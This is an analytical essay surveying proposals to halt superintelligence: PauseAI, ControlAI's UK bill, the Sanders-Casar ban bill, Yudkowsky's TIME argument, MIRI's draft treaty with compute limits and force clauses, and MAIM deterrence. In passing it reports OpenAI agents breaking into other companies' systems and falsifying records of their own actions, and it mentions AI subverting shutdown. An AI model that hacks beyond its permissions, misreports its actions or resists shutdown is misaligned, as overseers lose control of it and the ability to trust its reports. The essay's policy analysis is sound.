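PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would enforce the treaty and decide which training runs could go ahead. Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans, would be exempt.

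PauseAI relies on small legal demonstrations and on volunteers who write to their representatives. It held its first protest in May 2023 outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. In June 2025 its members staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. They accused Google of breaking a promise made at a 2024 summit in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing proper details of its safety tests. In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint. This demand was much smaller than a global treaty, but a politician could support it without believing in superintelligence. PauseAI rules out violence and lawbreaking, whereas some other groups blockade company offices.

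ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction, concentrates on legislators. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its precursors, and have the British government open negotiations on an international agreement. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped with the draft. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has since introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Parliament, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, and Parliament gives these so little time that they very rarely become law. Even if it passed, it would not bind American companies in the United States.

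### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the Hugging Face attack and admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. It also quotes promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, and cites a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023. Sanders and Casar present their bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises.

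Sanders and Casar narrowed their bill's definition of superintelligence in the three weeks before it reached Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their first summary, covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so this version would have banned what the leading companies openly say they are trying to build. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

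Both versions also count a system as superintelligence if it could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government, even if it is worse than people at most other things. Without this provision, a system capable of catastrophic hacking could fall outside the definition because it was bad at unrelated tasks. But nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity, so regulators would have to infer this from lesser capabilities.

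The bill's permanent ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). A separate ban applies to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

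The precursors may matter more than the main ban because some of them already exist. OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions during the Hugging Face incident. Depending on how strictly officials read the word "deceive", that could count as a capacity to deceive humans, and the bill would then cover models that companies have already built.

The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Taken literally, the ban on modification would also stop a company from retraining a released model to repair a fault.

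At the rate given earlier, ten thousand H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. That threshold is ten times the limit Scher and colleagues propose for a worldwide treaty. On their estimates, it would also have missed DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which used about half that much compute or less. The annual adjustment is essential because rising algorithmic efficiency would otherwise let stronger models fall below the threshold every year. A secretary who raised the threshold to spare industry could make the pause ineffective without repealing the law.

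The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce its rules, with a board of scientific advisers. Companies would submit plans to the department before developing a model and need its approval before deploying one to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifetimes and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. It could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. If someone built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

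These powers go well beyond those of the outside evaluators Anthropic has invited in, because the department could stop a project before training began. The department would need to hire people who understand frontier models, and AI companies pay them far more than a government can.

Under the Sanders and Casar bill, certain company decision-makers, and people who belong to no company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly breaking the law. The Standard reports that others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and the government could seize intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

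Penalties this large make sense if the sponsors are right about the danger. A fine wouldn't deter a company that expected superintelligence to make it the richest in history. But personal liability gives executives a reason to refuse to build it, and the industry ban gives engineers a reason too.

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, this part of the bill requires only bureaucratic steps, not scientific consensus or a vote, so it is much easier to tell when its conditions have been met. But an administration that disliked AI could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving posts empty, while one that favoured the industry could end it within months by writing weak rules. The department would still have to approve each advanced system individually afterwards.

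The bill has no such provision for lifting its ban on superintelligence, which would last until a later Congress changed the law. Signatories of the Statement, by contrast, accept that the world might one day build superintelligence safely. In that respect, Sanders is asking for more than Hinton and Bengio did in 2025.

### Support, opposition and the new Congress

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

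Some other people who worry about AI did not back the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The heads of two leading laboratories had already set a similar condition. Sanders's office quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too, and Amodei as saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Under the bill, by contrast, American companies would stop first, and the State Department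 would then try to persuade everyone else to do the same.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would give up medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs for families. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. His answer works for specialised tools, but less well for the next general-purpose model, which might also speed up medical research. If that model is above the threshold, the bill would delay any medical benefits, and its sponsors have to argue that the delay is worth it.

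Sanders made that argument on the Senate floor on 2 December, when he called AI a "national emergency". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he compared AI companies to a toy manufacturer whose products injure children and a restaurant whose food makes people sick, and asked why only AI companies could keep operating. He conceded that AI might turn out well without safeguards from Congress, but said he would "be rather safe than sorry", according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

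Sanders relied heavily on other people's warnings. He quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction within a few decades, and Bengio's remark that "we're playing with fire". Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he also cited Hubinger. Relying on experts is fair for a self-declared non-expert, though he chose the ones who agreed with him.

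His list of recent events is more mixed as evidence. He said Australia's prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent hacked the country's healthcare system. If that account is right, it is strong evidence of the problem he describes. He also cited disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and a multi-day outage of a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. These support a pause only if someone can show that AI caused them, since large computer systems failed long before AI agents existed.

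Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. Both versions were still in committee in late November. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his in the next one.

The new Congress should be friendlier to the bill, since Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original supporters, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. Sanders and Casar had asked for the same before the elections. But a Democratic majority does not mean the bill has a majority. On the day the sponsors unveiled it, Ro Khanna, one of the House Democrats' leading voices on China, called for a much milder measure, an agreement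 with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards.

Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", and The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the bill would need many Republican votes. It is very unlikely to become law before Trump leaves office in January 2029 unless he changes his mind, either on his own or in response to an accident. Until then, its main effect may be to show voters where candidates stand. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) concluded that even if the effort failed, Sanders evidently believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policy.

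### Moratoria on data centres

Six months earlier, on 25 March 2026, Sanders had introduced a different moratorium bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing it. The bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes both the 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence, so the sponsors are clearly thinking about loss of control.

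Most people who vote against data centres do so for other reasons, mainly utility bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Landes reports that roughly 45 local measures on data centres were on ballots in November and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Sanders said in his speech that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen a moratorium or limits on construction. Either the two counts cover different sets of votes or one of them is wrong, but restrictions usually won in both.

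These votes are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence. A resident who objects to noise and a higher electricity bill may not mind if the company builds the data centre in the next county and trains any model it wants there. A construction moratorium would also leave existing data centres running, so companies could still do any training run they can do now. It would limit how much compute they could add over the following years, unless they built abroad.

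The campaigns against frontier AI and against data centres share allies. Axios notes that Sanders and Bannon have both come out against data centres, and Bannon had already signed the Statement. This overlap gives opponents of frontier AI a large and angry constituency, but a company might satisfy that constituency by paying for its own power plant.

### What the public wants

Polls regularly find large majorities for caution, but what people appear to support depends a great deal on the question. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI and found that 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, while 60% of the same sample favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans". Sixty per cent is still a majority, but quoting the 87% as support for a moratorium would be misleading.

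In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Because the question mentions a drawback to safety rules, this is better evidence than a poll that doesn't mention one. But "more slowly" could mean a delay of a few weeks, and someone who chose it might accept Amodei's plan and strongly oppose Sanders's.

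In the autumn of 2025, shortly before publishing its Statement, FLI surveyed 2,000 American adults about the policy it was campaigning for. The survey is the closest thing to a test of public support for the Statement. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. About 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. The 64% combines two groups that would disagree over the Sanders bill, since people who say "not until it's safe" have not asked for a permanent ban.

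According to Hindustan Times, Sanders cited recent polling in his December speech in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their communities and 81% thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. Someone could hold both opinions and still want American companies to build superintelligence first, provided the data centres were elsewhere and Congress regulated AI a little more.

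## A worldwide halt enforced by treaty and, if need be, by force

Sanders and Casar would stop American companies first and then try to persuade other governments to follow. People who want a worldwide halt think this leaves the main problem unsolved, because a superintelligence built in any country would endanger people everywhere. They want one rule for every country, and some say states would have to enforce it with weapons if nothing else worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky made that case in TIME magazine on 29 March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute published its letter.

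### The argument in TIME

Set out as premises and a conclusion, Yudkowsky's case is:

1. If anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will die.
2. Making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. Researchers needed more than 60 to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and safety could take at least half as long.
3. They can't get there by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first serious error.
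4. A halt therefore has to be worldwide and open-ended, with no exemption for governments or armed forces.
5. States can enforce a halt by shutting down large clusters of AI chips, tracking every chip sold and capping the compute in any training run. They would have to lower the cap as training methods improved.
6. A country outside the agreement may build a large cluster anyway.
7. A war between states, even one that carries some risk of a nuclear exchange, is a smaller evil than the death of everyone.

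States should agree to shut down all large training runs. If intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

He was willing to consider one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and not on internet text, but he would have dropped it at once if it complicated the agreement. He also wanted China to see that the United States was not using the halt to get ahead.

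Yudkowsky didn't put numbers on the argument, but it has the form of a wager. Let p be the chance that a rogue project would kill everyone, r the share of that danger a strike would remove, and w the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war. Striking does less harm than waiting only if

p × r × (harm of extinction) > w × (harm of nuclear war)

Yudkowsky puts the probability of extinction from AI close to 1, so by his estimate even a risky strike is justified if it works. Someone who puts the probability at 5%, and thinks a strike would mostly buy time and remove a tenth of the danger, expects it to reduce the risk of extinction by only 0.5 percentage points. If that person also thinks the strike has a 10% chance of causing nuclear war, it makes sense only if extinction is more than 20 times as bad as the war. Some philosophers would say it is, since extinction also rules out every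 later generation, but few governments would bomb a nuclear power on that basis. Most of the disagreement about the article is over how likely AI is to cause extinction.

### What he meant by the airstrike

The article came up at a White House press briefing, and some critics read it as a call for nuclear strikes or for violence. Yudkowsky answered them on Twitter.

He had meant conventional weapons. He still thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons first made sense, and saw no reason to abandon it to ban large clusters of chips. He did accept the risk of nuclear retaliation. If a nuclear power outside the agreement built a data centre that might kill everyone, he thought the allies should destroy the data centre even if that country threatened a nuclear response. He did not consider refusing to sign grounds for an attack in itself.

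He also wanted the allies to announce all this well in advance. Suppose Britain, the United States and China came to believe that a large cluster could wipe out their populations, and Russia began to build one. Russia might expect a nuclear threat to make the allies back down, not knowing that they had already decided they could not. Yudkowsky blamed both world wars on this kind of misunderstanding. He thought the allies should be explicit even if they turned out to be mistaken about the danger from AI, because Russia would need to know what they believed and how they would act on it.

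He thought the word "violence" was being misused. Every law ultimately rests on force, he argued, since people who defy it go to jail and the police may shoot those who try to escape. But a state that enforces a public law or treaty is different from a person who decides alone to use a gun. For instance, he thinks restrictive zoning rules are wrong but still opposes shooting the city councillor who enforces them. He conceded that lawful force isn't always right, or unlawful force always wrong. He said he had been frank about the drawbacks of his treaty so that honest opponents could argue that they outweighed its benefits.

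Several common reports of the article are therefore wrong. Yudkowsky didn't propose nuclear strikes, attacks on countries merely for staying out, or attacks by private citizens. Nor did he ask anyone to bomb the data centres that existed in 2023. But he made the nuclear misreading easy by writing that governments should treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". Some of his defenders made the opposite mistake and described his plan as an ordinary treaty with strong enforcement. Treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and Yudkowsky himself calls an alliance that would strike countries outside it extraordinary.

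The clarifications do not answer the most serious criticisms. His precedent is Israel's destruction of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is poor evidence of how Russia or China would react. His plan also depends on intelligence about what another country is building. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and a data centre can serve many more purposes than a weapons plant. Above all, someone who thinks the danger is far from certain can accept every clarification and still reject the plan.

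Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to adopt the plan. "I expect that we all die," he wrote. He called it a last resort that a coalition of nuclear powers could choose if enough people decided they wanted to live.

### From the article to a draft agreement

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares kept the first premise but tied it to "anything remotely like current techniques" and to the present understanding of AI. A halt could therefore end if people came to understand AI better. They also argued for a very low limit, about eight of the best chips, on what anyone could own without monitoring. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence, so they would set the limit well below any plausible amount.

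Their colleagues at MIRI turned this into treaty language. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) gave a reason why rivals might keep such a treaty. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over an enemy, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. But that argument works only on governments that already believe a superintelligence would be misaligned. A government that expects to control its own would see it as the greatest weapon ever built. Scher also acknowledged that people may expect very large benefits from AI, and that its market is much bigger (he guessed about 30 times) than the one for the ozone-damaging chemicals that countries agreed to phase out in 1987.

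The finished draft appeared in November 2025. Scher and colleagues present it as an example for governments to negotiate over and describe its numbers as best guesses. They would keep the halt until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. The tests they suggest include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. They say this could take decades.

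They think only a worldwide agreement would last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the first members of an executive council, which could add others, and both would have to agree before the council took any new step. Either country could veto the decisions of a technical agency that would set detailed rules and coordinate inspections. In an emergency, the head of that agency could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

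Other countries would join partly to keep their hardware. Members could own large clusters under supervision and buy chips from one another, while non-members would normally get none. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing as a state, as it already does with international nuclear inspections.

### What the limits would stop

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approved methods and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep using models they had already trained, but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. The technical agency could make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

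To prevent people from evading these rules by training models in secret, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into facilities that inspectors could enter. Countries would have 120 days to do this. Private owners could keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely.

The reason for choosing 16 becomes clear from the time a training run takes:

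time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second for each chip × share of time in useful work)

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If sixteen of them spend half their time on useful work, they do 8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and reach 10²² operations in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks.

| Size of training run | Rule under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
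| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring and approval begin | About two weeks |
| 10²³ FLOP | Limit for further training of existing models | About five months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban begins | About four years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Banned | About 400 years |

A hobbyist or a university laboratory could therefore run small experiments without permission, while even a determined rule-breaker would need four years to reach the banned range. Scher and colleagues give shorter times of 7.3 days and two years because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips can do twice as fast. Even two years would leave time for someone to notice or talk. The draft also forbids owners from connecting small clusters to get around the limit.

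The protection would weaken quickly if training methods kept improving. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, then after about two and a half years one H100 could do what takes sixteen today. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. Methods can also improve suddenly, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required to about a seventh.

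The treaty would also restrict research. Member countries would have to forbid or supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. They couldn't fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Specialised work such as drug discovery could continue.

To check compliance, the United States and China would interview AI researchers and place auditors in some organisations, and the agency could track where former AI researchers work. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring them is less far-fetched than policing all of computer science. They also suggest that governments might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. In his talk, Scher called banning AI research "only a little crazy", because governments already forbid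 some kinds of research. He also named verifying the ban as one of the plan's weak points.

### The clauses on force

Under the draft treaty, if one member accuses another of cheating, the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can send inspectors, and the host country must admit them within 24 hours. The council can then demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

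However, both permanent powers would have to approve an inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Each would keep gathering its own intelligence and could use force without the council's permission.

Article XII lets any member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. The target can be another member, a country that never joined or one that has left. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, and force is a last resort. The permitted measures range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military action against AI hardware. The country that acts must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the operation to change a government. Members promise in advance not to retaliate against an action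 that meets these requirements, but this promise does not bind countries outside the agreement.

Three of the details give members much more freedom than the phrase "last resort" suggests. A government can skip the peaceful steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the case for the treaty is that AI moves fast. Its duty to limit harm to civilians applies only where practical and is "subject to mission requirements". Article II also presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove what a developer intended. A country could therefore, in principle, be attacked for building superintelligence because of a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the size of DeepSeek-R1's, although the force would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

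The council reviews each action afterwards. Since it decides by consensus, the United States could apparently block a finding against an American strike, and China could block one against a Chinese strike. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, handles this differently. Its article on force is nearly word for word the same, but the institutions around it differ.

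| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| First members of the council | The United States and China | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries |
| How the council decides | By consensus | Mostly by majority |
| Approval of a short-notice inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Who may use force | Any member | Any member |
| Review of force | The council | The council, which reports to a conference of all members |
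| Largest cluster without monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 H100s, twice the limit in the book |

Under the website's version, eight countries out of 15 could condemn an American airstrike or order an inspection in China. That guards better against abuse, but it also gives either power a reason to refuse to join. Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council because it could respond faster and because they think it reflects where power lies. The website says that its writers aren't policymakers or well versed in international law, and people who are would certainly change some of these clauses.

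MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement argues for writing the threat down because states that grasped the danger might attack AI projects with or without a treaty, and inspections and a procedure for disputes would give them alternatives. Scher and colleagues add that the threat deters better if everyone knows what would trigger it, which is Yudkowsky's point about the world wars. Both arguments are reasonable, but a written right to strike also gives a justification to a government that wants to attack a rival, and the rival may not be able to show in time that its data centre is harmless.

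A country could withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms are a response to North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions.

### What the authors concede

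Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Foreign inspectors could also learn military or commercial secrets. They write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". A halt of about five years might cut the risk substantially, but they want the option of a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

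They also accept that a government could abuse the powers to centralise chips and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison assumes someone builds an obedient superintelligence, which they think very unlikely with current methods. If they are right, preventing extinction is a better justification for the extra surveillance than preventing tyranny.

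Letting countries keep their chips is another compromise. A government that broke the agreement could quickly start a large training run, whereas one that had to build the chips and factories from nothing might need a decade or more. The authors judged that destroying the world's AI chips would sacrifice too much, including the ability to run today's models. They concede that they may have struck the wrong balance, and that a secret state project could still defeat the agreement.

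One of their assumptions may already be out of date. They wrote in 2025 that existing models didn't clearly seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves, so governments could police training and leave people free to run the models. If a model that can do substantial AI research already exists, they say, governments would also have to control its use, which requires more invasive checks. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up work on its successors, a treaty copied from the 2025 draft would leave the more dangerous activity, using models for AI research, largely unregulated.

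MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign a treaty soon, and it sketches a gradual route. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI against each other's power grids and hospitals, then set up secure lines of communication and warn each other of large training runs. They would accept binding limits only after testing ways to verify compliance. MIRI hopes that a crisis or a surge of public support would speed this up. This route is far more plausible than an immediate treaty, but it lets development continue during the years Yudkowsky thinks are the most dangerous.

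### ControlAI's version

ControlAI also asks for a worldwide ban, but its case centres on national laws and diplomacy. In September 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, responded to the executives who wanted to pace development. He argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and that only a worldwide prohibition would remove it. He made the same demand that month in TIME, where Yudkowsky's article had appeared. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments shouldn't wait for another warning shot.

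"Nothing" is too strong, since a delay could give researchers time to find out how to control the systems. Miotti would be more accurate to complain that pacing AI development doesn't change where it leads.

He would have the United States begin by banning superintelligence at home, then seek agreements with other countries one at a time and work with its allies to "prevent and deter" its development anywhere. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, recommends that Britain likewise legislate first and then assemble a coalition. Both proposals rely on the idea that no state gains from a technology that would strip every state of its power.

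Britain has moved some way in this direction since Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI. More than 70 MPs and peers have urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban and pursue an international agreement, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). The newspaper's commentator thinks the shift from treating AI as technology policy to treating it as national security matters more than whether Parliament passes a ban, because governments accept economic costs for national security that they would reject in technology policy. The bill's wording encourages that shift. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the relevant human authorities.

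Miotti would also ban less AI development than MIRI would. He says other AI development for defence and competitiveness should continue, whereas MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid companies to train another general-purpose model on the scale of those they sell today. His narrower ban is easier to support, but riskier if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can tell how close the threshold is. The British bill's effect would depend largely on how early officials began to restrict the precursors of superintelligence.

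Miotti's version leaves room for force. In a June essay for Persuasion, he wrote that the size of the industrial effort makes monitoring and "potential intervention" possible, and warned that both could become impossible within a few years as chips and methods improve. But he asks politicians to begin with a law and a negotiation, which they can support without defending an airstrike. They would face the harder decision about whether to use force later, if a country kept building after diplomacy and sanctions had failed.

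## Deterrence: threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

ControlAI and MIRI would start with a law or a treaty and keep force in reserve for countries that break it or stay out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers already deter each other without any agreement, because each can sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares strike first because the other could still destroy it in return.

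A halt treaty would stop everyone from building superintelligence, while MAIM would stop any one state from using it to dominate the rest and let development continue at whatever pace rivals would tolerate. MIRI's draft treaty would stop even a country years behind the frontier from training a large model, which its rivals would have little reason to care about under MAIM. But MAIM has no written limit. Hendrycks and colleagues say a state can expect sabotage if any single rival finds its project too dangerous, so in practice the most nervous power able to act sets the limit for everyone.

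Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and has since moved to Meta, where he made his vague November statement about losing control of self-improving AI. The three want America to make more AI chips at home, recruit foreign scientists, adopt AI weapons and keep advanced chips away from terrorists, but they don't ask it to slow down.

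"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. Its position on enforcement is closer to Yudkowsky's than to that of the 2023 letter, since it says states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. The paper also rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, has proposed. It argues that China would notice a project of that size and would not wait to find out whether the Americans gained lasting dominance or lost control of what they had built.

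### The argument, step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence would speed up all military research at once. A state that alone possessed it could dominate its rivals and might even find a way to neutralise their nuclear weapons.
2. The likeliest way to get so far ahead is an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement with no human involvement.
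3. A state that tried this could easily lose control of the result, which would endanger every other country too.
4. Rivals therefore face a threat to their survival whether the attempt succeeds or fails.
5. They have the means to stop it, because spying on an AI project and sabotaging it are much easier than protecting it.
6. They will use those means before the project is finished, and a state that understands this will not try for dominance.
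7. Misunderstandings could still turn sabotage into war, so states should agree on warnings, limits and inspections that keep the stand-off stable.

The first six steps are a forecast of how states will behave, and step 7 is advice. Hendrycks and colleagues think the forecast already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Someone can accept the forecast but hate what it predicts, or like the advice while doubting that China would ever act as the forecast requires.

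To show how a recursion might work, they imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think a recursion at full speed would probably lead to loss of control with today's safeguards. They also fear that governments would accept a risk of 10% or more of that outcome to avoid falling behind a rival. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere.

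Their historical examples support step 6 less well than they suggest. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that fear of a rising rival makes people consider preventive attacks, but the United States attacked neither country, though it had the means, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The paper also cites the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, which did happen, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

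### From spying to strikes

The ladder of possible responses has five rungs:

1. espionage
2. covert sabotage
3. overt cyberattacks
4. kinetic strikes on AI facilities
5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want every great power to know these rungs in advance, so that none mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a general war. They think kinetic strikes will probably be unnecessary, and they want states to get better at disrupting projects by cyberattack so that bombing isn't needed.

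Covert sabotage has a drawback as a deterrent, because a victim that thinks an ordinary fault ruined its training run loses time but gets no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage can itself discourage a project. They have a point, but they also say that early escalations can show a rival it has crossed a line, and a rival can't learn where the line is if it doesn't know who attacked it or whether anyone did.

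The other conditions for stability are harder for a government to accept, because some require it to leave itself exposed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, since a country that could shield itself might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that no state will fortify its largest AI projects. They also argue that fortifying them would not be worthwhile. Building a huge data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

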